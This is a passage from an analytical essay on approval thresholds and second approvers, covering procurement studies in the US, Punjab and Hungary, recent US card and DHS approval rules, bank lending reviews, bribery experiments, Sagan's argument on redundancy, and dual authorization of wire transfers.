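Carril fitted the model to data from before the 2011 change, and it predicted the overall effects of that change reasonably well.

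Congress later approved raising the threshold to $250,000. Carril estimated that this would leave the government better off, even though spending on contracts between $50,000 and $300,000 would grow by 8%. That increase has taken effect, and on October 1, 2025 the government raised the threshold again, to $350,000, in a regular adjustment for inflation. The same day, it raised the micro-purchase threshold, below which officials can usually buy without competing quotes, from $10,000 to $15,000.

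The new threshold is almost identical to Carril's optimum, but this is partly a coincidence. The estimate uses data from before the 2011 change, and US prices have risen by nearly half since then, so the equivalent today would be around $500,000. Inflation tightens any limit that stays fixed in dollars. The federal threshold stayed at $100,000 for 16 years and covered fewer purchases each year, though no one had decided that it should.

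### Punjab, where autonomy lowered prices

Carril had to infer the effect of discretion from records, but Bandiera, Best and colleagues (2021) tested it with an experiment in *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations*. Working with the government of Punjab, Pakistan, they randomly assigned 600 procurement officers in 26 districts to four groups. One group received more autonomy, one received performance pay, one received both, and the control group received neither.

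Procurement officers in Punjab buy things like paper, pens and cleaning products for government offices. Before a vendor gets any money, the officer has to submit the paperwork to the Accountant General, an independent federal agency with an office in each district. Its staff can delay any payment by asking for more documents. In a survey, many more officers said that incomplete paperwork would seriously damage their careers than said the same of overpaying.

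Each officer in the autonomy group received 100,000 rupees (about $1,000) in cash, around 10% of an average officer's budget, to spend without prior approval. Auditors could still check this spending after the year ended. For all other purchases, officers received an official checklist of the documents the Accountant General's office could demand, so its staff could no longer invent new requirements.

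In the two-year experiment, the researchers compared the prices officers paid for 25 common goods, adjusting for the exact type of item. Autonomy lowered prices by 9%. The researchers estimate that the savings from this fairly small group of offices would pay to run five schools or add 75 hospital beds. Performance pay alone, with prizes of between half a month's and two months' salary, lowered prices by 3%, a drop that could have been due to chance.

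The effect of autonomy depended on how quickly the monitor approved purchases. The researchers measured how slow each district's office was by the share of purchases it approved at the very end of the fiscal year. Autonomy made no difference to prices where monitors were prompt, but lowered them by up to 20% where monitors held most purchases up. Performance pay lowered prices by 6% where monitors were prompt, but had no effect where they held back more than 48% of purchases until the end of the year.

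This makes sense if delays kept prices high. A vendor who may wait months for payment will charge more, and some won't sell to the government at all. A corrupt monitor can also demand something in return for approving a payment before the budget expires. A bonus doesn't help an officer much with either problem, but cash lets the officer pay the vendor immediately. Officers with slow monitors also spent more time on procurement once they had autonomy. The researchers estimate that this extra time explains about 62% of the price effect.

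The researchers assigned officers to groups at random, but they couldn't assign monitors to districts at random, so slow districts may differ from prompt ones in other ways. They also introduced the cash and the checklist together, so the 9% doesn't show how large the cash limit should be. Autonomy lasted for only one of the two years, and officers might have stolen more if they'd had longer to find ways of doing it.

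### Hungary, where discretion raised prices

Hungary changed its rules in the same direction in 2011, with a worse result. Until then, public agencies had to use open auctions for most purchases. The new law let them choose which firms to invite, as long as they invited at least three and the contract's expected value was below 25 million forint (about $90,000).

Szucs (2017), in *Discretion and Corruption in Public Procurement*, studied about 51,000 contracts from 2009 to 2014. After a reform, the share of contracts for which agencies used high-discretion procedures rose from about 3.5% to more than half. A large spike of contracts appeared just below 25 million forint, which suggests that agencies set the expected value to avoid an auction.

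Contracts just below the threshold cost 9% more, relative to their expected value, than contracts just above it, and the winning firms were about 32% less productive. This comparison exaggerates the effect of discretion, because agencies that wanted to favor someone would have kept their contracts below the threshold. Szucs corrected for this by comparing contracts before and after the reform and modeling which agencies moved below the threshold. Depending on the method, discretion raised prices by 6% to 8% and lowered the productivity of the winning firms by 10% to 12%.

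Political connections seem to explain part of this. Agencies chose the invitation procedure more often when a bidder had links to the governing party, and in those cases they were willing to give up 25 percentage points more of the contract's value to qualify for it.

Szucs estimates that the best threshold would have been around 6 million forint (about $21,000), roughly a quarter of the actual one. A threshold of zero would have been worse because the agencies that wanted to favor an unproductive firm were the most willing to shrink a contract to get under the threshold. With a low threshold, they would have had to shrink it a lot, so less money would have gone to those firms.

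### Why the studies disagree

Each of these studies looked at a different kind of discretion, and the rules that it replaced were also different:

| Study | What officials gained | What it replaced | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carril, US | Simplified procedures up to a higher value | A long procedure with heavy oversight | More purchases, and better contracts under the lighter rules |
| Bandiera and colleagues, Punjab | About $1,000 in cash and a fixed list of documents | Open-ended paperwork checks, often slow | Prices 9% lower |
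| Szucs, Hungary | A choice of which firms to invite | Open auctions | Prices 6% to 8% higher |

Some of the disagreement is about officials' motives. Carril estimates that most officials try to do a good job, while in the Hungarian data, many agencies favor connected firms. In the formula, this is a difference in q, and a higher q means a lower threshold.

But the people can't explain everything, since Punjab had plenty of corruption and autonomy still lowered prices there. Bandiera and colleagues cite other research finding that laws restricting procurement help in most low-income countries and do harm in richer ones, but their own result doesn't fit that pattern neatly. The more useful difference seems to be how the rule affected prices. An open auction lowers prices because firms compete, even if no official is paying attention. A check on paperwork lowers prices only if the checker cares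 about prices and acts quickly, and in Punjab many did neither.

An organization setting its own limits therefore has to specify what "review" means. Requiring three competing quotes above $10,000 and requiring the finance director's signature above $10,000 are different rules with different values of d, and the right threshold for one may be wrong for the other.

### The $1 limit on US government cards

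Federal employees use government charge cards for travel and small purchases. In February 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs the card program, asked the Department of Veterans Affairs to reduce the limit on all its purchase and travel cards to $1, with a few narrow exceptions. GSA also asked the heads of 15 other agencies to reduce their card limits and use fewer cards, according to Federal News Network's *VA gets GSA request to slash total number of employees who hold* (2025). On February 26, President Trump ordered agencies to freeze employees' cards for 30 days as far as the law allowed.

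The people who wanted tighter control cited real problems. Ernst and Comer, two Republican members of Congress who asked GAO to look into the cards, pointed to an audit by the Defense Department's inspector general that found 7,805 transactions at "known high-risk merchants", including casino ATMs. They also cited an earlier GAO review in which none of the department's card officials interviewed could give an example of analyzing spending patterns to save money.

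A $1 limit is a poor way to stop people using casino ATMs. Card issuers can block whole categories of merchant, and blocking casinos that way would not have stopped purchases of laboratory supplies. The GSA Office of Inspector General rated the overall risk in GSA's own travel card program as low, based on fiscal year 2024 data. GSA cut the limits on those cards to $1 as well.

Approving exceptions is also hard to justify on cost. The average card transaction in fiscal year 2025 was $480, according to GSA's *Statistics and Reports*. If approving an exception costs $60, the approval would have to save 12.5% of the average purchase to break even. With the loss and detection rates from the earlier example, that would require about 42% of purchases to be bad.

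By late March, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Trump's cost-cutting body, had audited about 557,000 cards. The Washington Times (2025) reported that DOGE had canceled or limited more than half of them. As a result, scientists at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration couldn't order equipment to repair ships and radars, laboratories at the Food and Drug Administration waited for basic supplies, and National Park Service employees canceled trips to oversee maintenance.

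The freeze ended on March 28, but the low limits remained. GSA's *Guidance on the Charge Card Freeze* (2025) told agencies to keep reducing cards to the minimum they needed and to approve exceptions where necessary. From August 2025, agencies had to report every month how many cards had a limit above $1. GSA enforced the guidance until it archived the document on January 13, 2026.

Total spending fell less than 1%, from $39.7 billion in fiscal year 2024 to $39.4 billion in fiscal year 2025. GSA reports that the average transaction rose from $441 to $480, which implies that the number of transactions fell from about 90 million to 82 million. ExecutiveGov also gives 82 million for 2025.

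So employees made about 9% fewer transactions but spent nearly the same amount. These totals measure the freeze's effect only roughly, because the fiscal year started in October 2024, almost five months before the freeze, and they include fuel cards, which the order didn't cover. They also don't show how many purchases employees delayed or moved to another method of payment. Still, card spending would probably have dropped more if small wasteful purchases had been a large part of it.

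### Personal approval above $100,000 at Homeland Security

The other case involved much larger sums. On June 11, 2025, Kristi Noem, then Secretary of Homeland Security, ordered that she personally approve any grant or contract above $100,000. Her department includes the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which pays for disaster relief and routinely signs contracts far above that amount.

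At the start of Trump's second term, the department reviewed only contracts and grants above $25 million. A Washington Post analysis in The Spokesman-Review's *Internal memos hint at Mullin’s first changes as DHS secretary* found that about 1% of the department's contracts exceeded $25 million and about 31% exceeded $100,000. The new $100,000 threshold therefore sent roughly 31 times as many contracts to one person, the Secretary.

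The most detailed account of the result comes from Senate HSGAC Minority staff, the Democratic staff of the Senate's homeland security committee. Whistleblowers gave them FEMA's internal tracker, which listed 1,062 requests from that one agency of the department up to September 8, 2025, or about 12 a day including weekends.

By that date the Secretary had approved about 13% of them, and an approval took three weeks on average. The staff counted 1,034 requests as delayed or still pending. This wait was added to the earlier reviews, which all stayed in place. The Democrats had a political interest in criticizing the policy, and a department spokeswoman had told the press that Noem reviewed all contracts within 24 hours. But that claim is hard to reconcile with the order itself, which asked for at least five days for each review.

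The rule drew heavy criticism after flash floods in central Texas on July 4, 2025, which killed 138 people. According to the Senate staff, approvals for that disaster, including those for search and rescue teams and a call center contract, took 12 days on average. The staff also cited reporting that FEMA answered only 15,000 of 55,000 calls from survivors between July 6 and July 10. The department denied this and said it had responded to every call.

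David Richardson, who was running FEMA at the time, denies that the agency withheld essential support from Texas. He says in The Pulse of NH's *Former FEMA administrator speaks out about Kristi Noem's downfall, deadly Texas flooding* that he overrode headquarters and sent the help. He had expected a major disaster to need at least $500 million in contracts a day, which would mean 500 approvals a day even if every contract were worth $1 million. An emergency power like SJVN's, which lets an officer act first and seek approval within 14 days, would have let him do this without defying the rule.

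In the earlier example, three days of delay at 0.1% of the value per day cancelled the benefit of a review. A three-week delay at that rate costs 2.1%, seven times what the review saves. Delays in disaster relief probably cost more than that, and some of the harm isn't financial.

People also worked around the threshold. The Senate staff cite reports of a sharp rise in contracts worth $99,999, and one of the department's agencies gave the software company Palantir a contract for $99,999.99.

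This evidence doesn't show how many bad contracts the reviews stopped. The 13% approval rate can't be used to work that out, because the other 87% includes requests that were still waiting. Requiring one person's approval also doesn't guard against that person's own bad decisions. Shortly before Trump fired Noem in March 2026, members of Congress questioned her about a $220 million advertising campaign awarded to firms with Republican connections. She said the award was competitive and legal and that no political appointees were involved.

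Her successor, Markwayne Mullin, rescinded the rule at the start of April 2026. About $2.2 billion in FEMA money was awaiting approval that day, according to the Associated Press' *DHS boss rescinds restrictive $100,000 approval process* (2026). *Markwayne Mullin has started making policy changes at DHS* (Grayer and Williams, 2026) describes the replacement, under which the deputy secretary approves contracts above $25 million and the heads of the department's agencies approve the rest. The threshold is the same as in early 2025, but the person approving is one level lower than then.

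The contracts themselves are taking longer to sort out. Hesson and Shepardson (2026) report in *US Homeland Security cancels most pending Noem-era contracts after review* that by June Mullin had canceled most of the unsigned contracts from Noem's time. He said the department couldn't easily get out of the signed ones, and its inspector general had several investigations open.

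## Deciding whether a second approver will help

Adding an approver, as Homeland Security did, relies on the new person catching bad requests that the others missed. A few error rates are enough to estimate how many more bad requests another approver would catch and how many more good ones would be refused.

### What two checkers miss

Suppose one checker misses 10% of bad cases, so 100 out of every 1,000 get through. A second checker with the same miss rate would let through 10 of those 100, or 1% of the total, but only if the second checker is no more likely to miss those cases than other bad cases.

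In practice they often miss the same cases. They may be reading the same forged invoice, or the same manager may have trained them. Suppose 30% of misses have a cause that affects both checkers. Of the 100 cases that the first checker misses, 30 then get past both. Each checker also misses 7% of cases for separate reasons, and those misses coincide in about 5 cases per 1,000. In total, both miss 35 in 1,000:

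0.3 × 0.1 + 0.07² = 0.0349

This is three and a half times the rate for independent checkers, and adding more checkers hardly reduces it. A third checker brings it down to 3.03%, and a hundred would still miss 3%, because a common-cause failure affects all of them at once.

Engineers can show that enough unreliable components, suitably arranged, make a completely reliable system. Sah (1991), in *Fallibility in Human Organizations*, notes that this requires infinitely many components, and therefore infinite cost. Even an infinite number of checkers would all miss that 3%, because those misses have a shared cause.

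Two checkers with nothing in common can also miss the same cases, because some cases are harder than others. If a fifth of bad invoices are so well forged that anyone has a 50% chance of missing them, and everybody catches the rest, each checker misses 10% of bad invoices. A quarter of the good forgeries get past both checkers, which is 5% of all bad invoices.

An organization can estimate how often two approvers miss the same bad files by having them separately check the same set, with known bad files mixed in. If the set has 300 bad files and each person misses 10% of them, they would both miss about three if their errors were independent. If they both miss ten, about a third of each person's misses are shared.

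### Good requests that two vetoes refuse

Approvers also refuse some good requests. If each of two approvers independently refuses 5% of good requests, and both have to approve, 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% get through. The share refused rises from 5% to 9.75%.

In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), Sah and Stiglitz compared two ways of combining the judgments of fallible people. In a hierarchy, a project needs approval at every level. In a polyarchy, any one of several people can approve it, as when an entrepreneur turned down by one bank tries another. A hierarchy lets through fewer bad projects but rejects more good ones, and a polyarchy does the reverse. In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988), they added committees and asked how many members should have to agree.

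With the error rates above, and independent approvers except in the last row, the rules compare like this:

| Rule | Bad requests approved | Good requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| One approver | 10% | 5% |
| Both of two must approve | 1% | 9.75% |
| Either of two may approve | 19% | 0.25% |
| Two of three must approve | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| Both must approve, 30% of misses shared | 3.5% | 9.75% |

The two-of-three rule approves fewer bad requests and refuses fewer good ones than a single approver. It also takes little more work than giving each of two approvers a veto, because the third person only needs to look when the first two disagree, which happens with about one good request in ten. Organizations that treat every disagreement as a refusal are probably giving up good purchases for a small gain in safety.

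The value of a second approver depends heavily on what share of requests are bad. Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests are bad and 30% of misses are shared. The second approver then stops 0.65 more bad requests on average and refuses 47 more good ones, or 72 good requests refused for each extra bad one stopped. Adding the approver is worthwhile only if a bad request does at least 72 times as much harm as a wrong refusal, before counting anybody's time. If 100 of the 1,000 are bad, the ratio falls to about 7. A second approver should therefore review the riskier requests, which can't be identified by amount alone.

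### A bank where a second decision halved defaults

The strongest evidence in favor comes from a bank that selected cases this way. Berg (2014), in *Playing the devil's advocate*, studied 76,372 mortgage applications to a large European bank between February 2008 and September 2011. A loan officer entered the applicant's details, and the bank's software calculated a credit rating and the loan's size relative to the home's value. Loan officers could approve applications with safer combinations of the two alone. The other 11% needed approval from a risk manager, who never spoke to the applicant but read the file, questioned the loan officer by phone or email, and normally decided within a day or two.

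The bank rewarded loan officers for the volume they lent. It paid risk managers a fixed salary, and when too many loans went bad, people at the bank blamed the risk managers.

In May 2009 the bank extended the approval rule to more applications, which let Berg compare defaults before and after the change. Among the newly covered applications, the odds that a borrower defaulted within two years fell by almost 60% relative to applications that the change didn't affect. Default rates dropped suddenly that month, so a gradual economic recovery can't explain the decline.

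Berg also compared applications on either side of the cutoff. For loans of between 90% and 100% of the home's value, applications rated 5 stayed with the loan officer and those rated 6 went to a risk manager. Although 6 is the worse rating, 2.54% of borrowers rated 6 defaulted, compared with 4.36% of those rated 5. Before May 2009, there was no such drop in defaults between the two ratings.

Loan officers could have changed an applicant's details to keep a file away from the risk managers. The bank's system kept the details they had first entered, so Berg could correct for this. The correction lowered the estimated reduction in defaults only from 3.3 to 2.9 percentage points.

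The risk managers also turned away people who would have repaid. Berg estimates that about 5% of the borrowers near the line would have defaulted without risk managers, and half that share with them. If risk managers rejected a third of the applications, about 10% of the rejected borrowers would have defaulted. Berg gives 15%, which doesn't follow from his formula but fits his statement that they rejected about a fifth. On these figures, for each default they prevented, they refused six to nine borrowers who would not have defaulted in the first two years.

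That still looks like a good trade for the bank. With a 10% to 15% default rate over two years, and 69% of the money recovered after a default, the rejected loans would have lost about 1.5% to 2.3% of their value a year, more than the bank's margin of about 1%.

Berg attributes the result to opposing incentives, like those of a prosecutor and a defense lawyer. Experience doesn't seem to explain it, since risk managers improved the decisions of experienced loan officers as much as those of new ones. But the bank never tried a second approver who was also paid for volume, so Berg can't separate the effect of the risk managers' incentives from that of a second person reading the file.

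### Six banks where loan officers adjusted to the check

Brown, Schaller and colleagues (2015), in *Internal Control and Strategic Communication within Firms*, found much less benefit from a second approver in loans to small businesses. They examined 10,568 credit ratings of 3,661 clients at six Swiss banks from 2006 to 2013. A loan officer answered seven questions about the client's management and prospects, and software combined the answers with the client's accounts into a rating from 1 to 8. The loan officer could then override the rating, giving reasons. A credit officer also had to approve about 77% of ratings and could change them. Loan officers knew in advance which ratings needed approval.

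Loan officers proposed higher ratings when those ratings needed approval. The difference was about 0.2 steps on average, equivalent to raising one client in five by a full step. The officers' pay or promotion depended partly on lending volume, so they had a reason to ask for more than they expected to get.

Credit officers reversed only about one in eight of the inflated rating steps. They mostly corrected overrides, which stand out in a file, and rarely changed flattering answers to the seven questions. Experienced loan officers seem to have learned this, since they inflated the answers while newer colleagues relied on overrides. Correcting a loan officer's rating did not change what that officer proposed the next time.

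Brown and colleagues could check which clients later defaulted at two of the banks. Loan officers' upgrades helped predict this. Among weaker clients whose ratings needed no approval, a one-step upgrade was associated with a default rate 4 percentage points lower, against an average of 12.5%. Upgrades were about as informative when a rating did need approval, so loan officers were probably inflating ratings mainly for clients who deserved it. The credit officers' corrections were unrelated to who defaulted.

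There are reasons not to lean too hard on this:

- The banks chose for themselves which ratings needed approval. Only one of the six used both arrangements on a large scale, and there the inflation was about half as big and could have been due to chance once the researchers accounted for loan officers' experience.
- The default analysis has only 161 defaults in it, so a modest benefit from the corrections could have gone unnoticed.

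The studies also differ in that Berg measured whether the loans the bank made went bad, while Brown and colleagues measured whether changes to ratings were informative. A credit officer who never improves a rating might still improve lending by refusing a loan.

Still, the difference in the kind of information probably matters. In one of Berg's examples, a couple wanted to buy an old house that clearly needed work, and nobody had budgeted for repairs. A risk manager could see the problem in the appraisal. In small business lending, much depends on the loan officer's impression of the owner, which the credit officer gets secondhand from someone who wants the loan approved. The Argentine bank that Liberti and Mian studied had the same difficulty, and subjective grades lost influence there once decisions left the branch.

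### Bribing two officials

People recommend a second approver to guard against corruption as well as error and optimism. They argue that two people are harder to bribe than one.

*Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schikora, 2011) tested this with 192 participants in Munich. One player, acting as a firm, could send up to 12 units of money to a player acting as an official, and the experimenter tripled the amount. An official who accepted could then deliver a favor that gave the firm 16 units, cost the official 4 and cost the public 24. The public's loss fell either on other participants in the room or on a donation to Doctors Without Borders. The same players dealt with each other for ten rounds, and the instructions never mentioned bribery.

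In some sessions one official decided alone, and in others two decided together. If the two disagreed twice, they could exchange messages for a minute. If they still disagreed, the honest choice won, so either official could block a deal.

With a single official, 25% of possible deals succeeded. With two, 47% succeeded when each official received the full bribe, and 42% when they split it. If the two had decided independently, each at the single official's rate, about 6% would have succeeded.

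Schikora's explanation is that a corrupt deal depends on trust, since an official can take the money and do nothing. Over ten rounds, officials earn more by delivering the favor so that the bribes keep coming, and pairs worked this out better than individuals did. In the pairs' messages, arguments about profit displaced arguments about the harm to others. Pairs delivered more often than single officials in return for larger bribes, and slightly less often for small ones.

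The game leaves out one of the main reasons a second official might help, which is that one could report the other. A fixed cost of 4 units represents the risk of getting caught, however many people know. So the experiment is good evidence that a veto does little when both officials gain from the same deal and can talk it over, but it doesn't show that pairs of officials are more corrupt in general.

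Results vary with the design. *Do two bribe less than one?* (Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch, 2019) put the second person on the briber's side, which reduced bribes when people played the game repeatedly but not when they played it once.

One difference between the experiments is that Schikora's officials could talk to each other, while Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch's bribers couldn't. Horten (2018), in *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle*, a student seminar paper from the University of Passau, tried to isolate the effect of communication. In a game with 177 participants, a bribe worked only if two officials both accepted it. In one version, the officials could chat for 30 seconds first.

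Individual officials accepted 50% of bribes without a chat and 52% with one. But both officials accepted 25% of bribes without a chat, as expected if they decided independently (0.5 × 0.5), and 41% with one. The share that both rejected also rose, from 25% to 38%. Chatting made the two officials' decisions match more often, just as shared causes make two checkers more likely to make the same mistake.

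This is weak evidence by itself. The participants played for snacks, and the harm to society was that Horten tore up a sheet of paper for each successful bribe. The statistical test also treats every bribe as separate, although the same people decided up to five times. But the result fits the arithmetic very closely.

### Sagan's case against adding people

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, American officials rushed to put more guards at nuclear sites. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that this could make the sites less secure. Leaders need to be seen acting after a disaster, and adding people is the simplest response. Many approval chains get longer for the same reason. Sagan gave three ways adding people can backfire.

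The extra person may bring in a fault that defeats everyone else. An aircraft with more engines is less likely to lose them all, but more likely to have an engine catch fire and destroy the plane. Among guards, the equivalent is an insider who helps an attacker. If one guard in 200 would do so, a force of 10 has about a 5% chance of including at least one, and a force of 40 has an 18% chance. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, which Sagan later wrote with the nuclear security researcher Matthew Bunn, cites a database in which guards committed 41% of the insider thefts at guarded sites outside the nuclear industry.

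In a passage quoted by the website fs.blog, Sagan also argues that "independence in theory (or in design) is not necessarily independence in fact".

The next problem is shirking, where each person does less because others are there. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, connects this with the bystander effect, the finding that people are less likely to step in when others are present. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, gives the example of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which more than 100 people had reviewed. It crashed, apparently because someone had installed switches upside down. Norman suspects that fewer reviewers would have been more likely to find the fault, though one crash isn't enough evidence for that.

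Two checkers do worse than one only if each becomes much less careful because of the other. If a lone checker misses 10% of bad cases, two checkers whose misses are independent do no better once each misses about 32%, since the chance that both miss a case is then 0.32 × 0.32, or about 10%. If 30% of their misses are shared, they reach that point at 24%. Each checker would therefore have to miss two or three times as many cases before adding the second did harm, although the benefit shrinks gradually before then.

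Sagan's third problem is overcompensation, where people take bigger risks because they feel protected. Norman gives the example of drivers who go faster when they wear seat belts. The buyers in the last section did the same when they became careless because an approver would look at their orders.

### How strong the effects are

Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, agreed that guards affect each other's performance, and even added reasons of his own, such as overtired staff and hurried background checks. His objection was that nobody had measured how strong the effects were. In Sagan's illustration, one guard is 75% effective, and each added guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. Bunn changed one assumption, so that each added guard instead reduces everyone's effectiveness by 15% of its current level, or by 5%. Treating each guard as a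 separate chance to stop an attack gives these results for the whole force:

| Guards | 15 points off each time | 15% off each time | 5% off each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

In Sagan's version, protection collapses at six guards. In the others, extra guards soon stop helping but do little damage, at least in a small force. Bunn found the collapse implausible, because experienced people use far more than six guards at many sites. He also noted that adding guards can help. Guards at some American plants said they would run from an attack because they were hopelessly outgunned, and a larger force might stay and fight. A larger force also has enough people for a rule that nobody does a critical job alone.

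The second row of the table, the relevant one for approvals, shows that two people do better than one even under Sagan's pessimistic assumption. The disagreement starts with the third person, so his argument is a better reason to shorten a chain of six signatures than to refuse a second one.

Other replies differed, and Ghaffarzadegan summarizes several of them. Yellman thought Sagan had overemphasized the pitfalls. Apostolakis doubted that adding guards counts as redundancy, because one guard can't necessarily do the whole job. According to Carroll, redundancy's most important effect is making people feel safe. Westrum, in *Increasing the number of guards at nuclear power plants*, considered a plant's culture more important than its number of guards, and expected extra guards to do little at badly run sites.

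Ghaffarzadegan built a computer simulation of Sagan's three mechanisms. In the simulation, insiders made security fall as the site hired more guards, and shirking wasted effort and made the insider problem worse. Overcompensation didn't cause a decline by itself, but it left the site more exposed to an insider. Since the model assumes these mechanisms, it can't show that they occur in real guard forces. It also assumes that the capacity to supervise guards stays fixed as their number grows. A company that adds approvers without anyone checking how they approve is in the same position.

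Bunn suggested collecting data on how performance changes with the size of the guard force, using the mock attacks that American nuclear sites already stage with equipment like that used in laser tag. Planting known bad requests in an approver's queue is a much cheaper way to apply the same idea.

### What a second approver needs

A second approver needs a source of information that the first person doesn't control. The Swiss credit officers lacked one, and they couldn't tell deserved praise of a client from flattery. One independent fact can be enough, such as the storeroom's answer on whether anybody needs 200 chairs or, for a payment, an account number obtained from somewhere other than the invoice. It also helps if the second approver reaches a view before seeing the first one's. Schikora's officials decided separately at first, but they could then persuade each other, so a disagreement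 is better settled by a third person than sent back to the same two.

The approver's interests should differ from those of the person asking. A sales director who shares a bonus with the sales team isn't much of a check on its discounts. But an approver who gets blamed for every bad decision and never for a lost opportunity will refuse almost everything. Berg's bank dealt with this through an understanding that risk managers would accept a certain share of applications, and they accepted about 80%.

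Approvers also need time. At Homeland Security, FEMA alone sent the Secretary about 12 requests a day, so spending half an hour on each would have taken six hours a day, including weekends. Before an organization writes an approval rule, it can work out how much time the approver will have for each request. If the answer is a minute, it should either send fewer requests or divide them among more approvers, which allows more time for each request without increasing the number of people who can veto it.

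Finally, the approver must be free to refuse. Almost all approvers have the formal right to do so, but an assistant who has to countersign the chief executive's expenses will seldom use it, and neither will a manager who has to explain each refusal to an angry department. A company can check its records to see whether approvers are free to refuse in practice. If 1% of requests are bad and an approver stops 60% of the bad ones, there should be about six justified refusals in every 1,000 requests. The chance of seeing none is about 1 in 400, so a company with no refusals in 1,000 requests has either unusually honest and careful staff or an approver who approves everything.

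## Running dual authorization in bank payments

Payments benefit from a second approver because a wire transfer is hard to reverse once the recipient has the money. Many banks offer dual authorization to business customers and also use it for their own transfers. Inside a bank, the number and seniority of approvers usually rise with the amount, according to the Indian newspaper Deccan Herald.

### One transfer from entry to reconciliation

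Suppose the company with the sample matrix owes a supplier $48,000 for laptops, and the department head has already approved the purchase. An accounts clerk enters the payment on the bank's website, using the invoice and the company's record of the supplier.

At this point the order is only pending. At one American bank, a pending order stayed in a separate queue until a second user logged in with a different name and password and approved it, according to the federal appeals court opinion in *Choice Escrow and Land Title, LLC v. BancorpSouth Bank* (Wollman, 2014).

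Before approving the order, the second person should check it against the invoice and the purchase order. If the clerk mistyped the amount as $84,000, a checker who reads the invoice first will probably notice, but one who only looks at the screen and remembers that the company bought some laptops may not. Some companies make the checker retype the amount and account number without seeing the clerk's version, and their software holds the order if the two don't match.

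Retyping doesn't help if the account number on the invoice is false. When a supplier's bank details are new or have changed, the checker has to phone the supplier on a number the company had before the invoice arrived.

Then someone releases the payment. In a small company this is usually the checker, while a larger one may use a third person. After release, the customer shouldn't count on the bank to notice anything odd. At BancorpSouth, six employees routed orders for the customer in the court case, and their job was to send the money to the right place, not to look for suspicious orders.

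The next morning, someone who took no part in the payment compares the bank's statement with the company's ledger. This is reconciliation.

| Step | What the person sees | What the step can catch | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | Invoice, purchase order, supplier's record | A bill for something nobody ordered, or a bill the company has already paid | The clerk's own typing errors |
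| Check | The pending order and the same documents | A wrong amount, payee or date | False details on the invoice, unless the checker phones the supplier |
| Release | Payee, account number and amount | An order that nobody at the company entered | An error that looks normal on the screen |
| Reconciliation | The bank's statement and the ledger | A payment that is missing from the ledger, or differs from it | A payment to a fraudster that the ledger shows as paid to the supplier |

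In the last case, the statement and the ledger both show $48,000 going out, so they agree. The company finds out when the real supplier asks for its money, possibly weeks later.

### Who bears the loss when a customer declines

Choice Escrow and Land Title was a Missouri company that held buyers' money until property sales closed. When it opened an account at BancorpSouth in 2009, the bank offered it dual authorization and a daily limit on transfers. Choice turned down both and signed a waiver for dual authorization, so either of two employees could send a wire alone.

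That November, Choice heard about a scam in which criminals used a virus to steal passwords and send money abroad. Choice asked the bank to limit foreign wires. The bank replied that it couldn't block only foreign ones and again recommended dual authorization. A director at Choice declined because one colleague was often alone in the office, which would make it "really tough unless we all shared pass words".

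In March 2010, someone who had infected an employee's computer sent $440,000 from Choice's account to a bank in Cyprus. Choice couldn't get the money back and sued.

The dispute came under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that American states adopt. Article 4A covers transfers by businesses, while a separate federal law protects consumers. It starts from the position that the bank bears the loss if a thief sends an order in a customer's name. The bank can shift the loss to the customer if the customer did authorize the order. It can also do so if the two had agreed on a security procedure and the bank shows that:

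- the procedure was commercially reasonable;
- the bank accepted the order in good faith, following that procedure and any written instructions from the customer.

A customer also bears the loss if it declined a commercially reasonable procedure and agreed in writing to be bound by orders the bank accepted under another one. BancorpSouth could therefore rely on having offered dual authorization, even though Choice never used it.

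Choice argued that dual authorization didn't suit such a small office. The court disagreed, partly because one employee could enter an order in the morning and another could approve it in the afternoon. Choice generally knew the dates of its closings in advance, and it could have authorized more employees. The colleague who was often alone wasn't authorized to send wires anyway.

Choice also argued that a person at the bank should have reviewed each order. The memo line on the disputed order read "invoice:equipment", which was odd for a company that handled property sales. The court answered that the bank had about 400,000 checking accounts and couldn't be expected to remember what each customer did. It contrasted the case with one where a bank had allowed $5 million of overdrafts on an account that usually held nothing.

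Choice lost, and the court also revived the bank's claim for its legal fees. A customer who signs such a waiver may therefore risk having to pay those fees as well as losing the money in the account.

The court's reasoning about dual authorization was sound, though a little optimistic. It noted that about one in every few thousand people who receive a malicious email clicks on it, so two employees were unlikely to fall for the same scam. If the rate is one in 3,000 and the two are independent, the chance is one in nine million. But colleagues often receive the same convincing email, and some share a computer. As with the two checkers in the last section, these shared causes would make the true chance much higher. Whatever the true chance, dual authorization also helps the company detect a break-in, because employees can see a pending order that nobody recognizes.

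A daily limit would have been less useful to Choice. Its wires ranged from a few thousand dollars to a few hundred thousand, and it had sent larger ones than the stolen $440,000. Any fixed limit high enough for its biggest closings would have let the theft through. Choice would have needed a low limit that it raised for each large closing.

Article 4A protects customers much less when their own staff send the money. If a clerk and a checker both believe a forged invoice and release the $48,000, the company has authorized the payment, and the bank can normally leave the loss with the company.

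### Citibank and Revlon, where three people made the same mistake

In August 2020, Citibank had to send $7.8 million in interest from the cosmetics company Revlon to Revlon's lenders. The payment was part of a restructuring of Revlon's loans, most of which weren't due for another three years. Citibank's software could handle the restructuring only if staff entered it as a full repayment of the loans. Staff then had to direct the loan principal to an internal "wash account", according to Dickinson Law's *“Bank Error in Your Favor” Only Works in Monopoly* (2022).

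According to the trial judge's findings, this meant typing the wash account into three fields. The person who entered the payment filled in only one. A second person checked the entry and a third approved it, and both believed one field was enough. Both looked at the right field and found what they expected, so they weren't careless in the ordinary sense.

The software displayed a warning that money would leave the bank, but the interest was supposed to leave, and the warning didn't give the amount. The trader in Citigroup's 2022 error also clicked past a warning with no figure in it.

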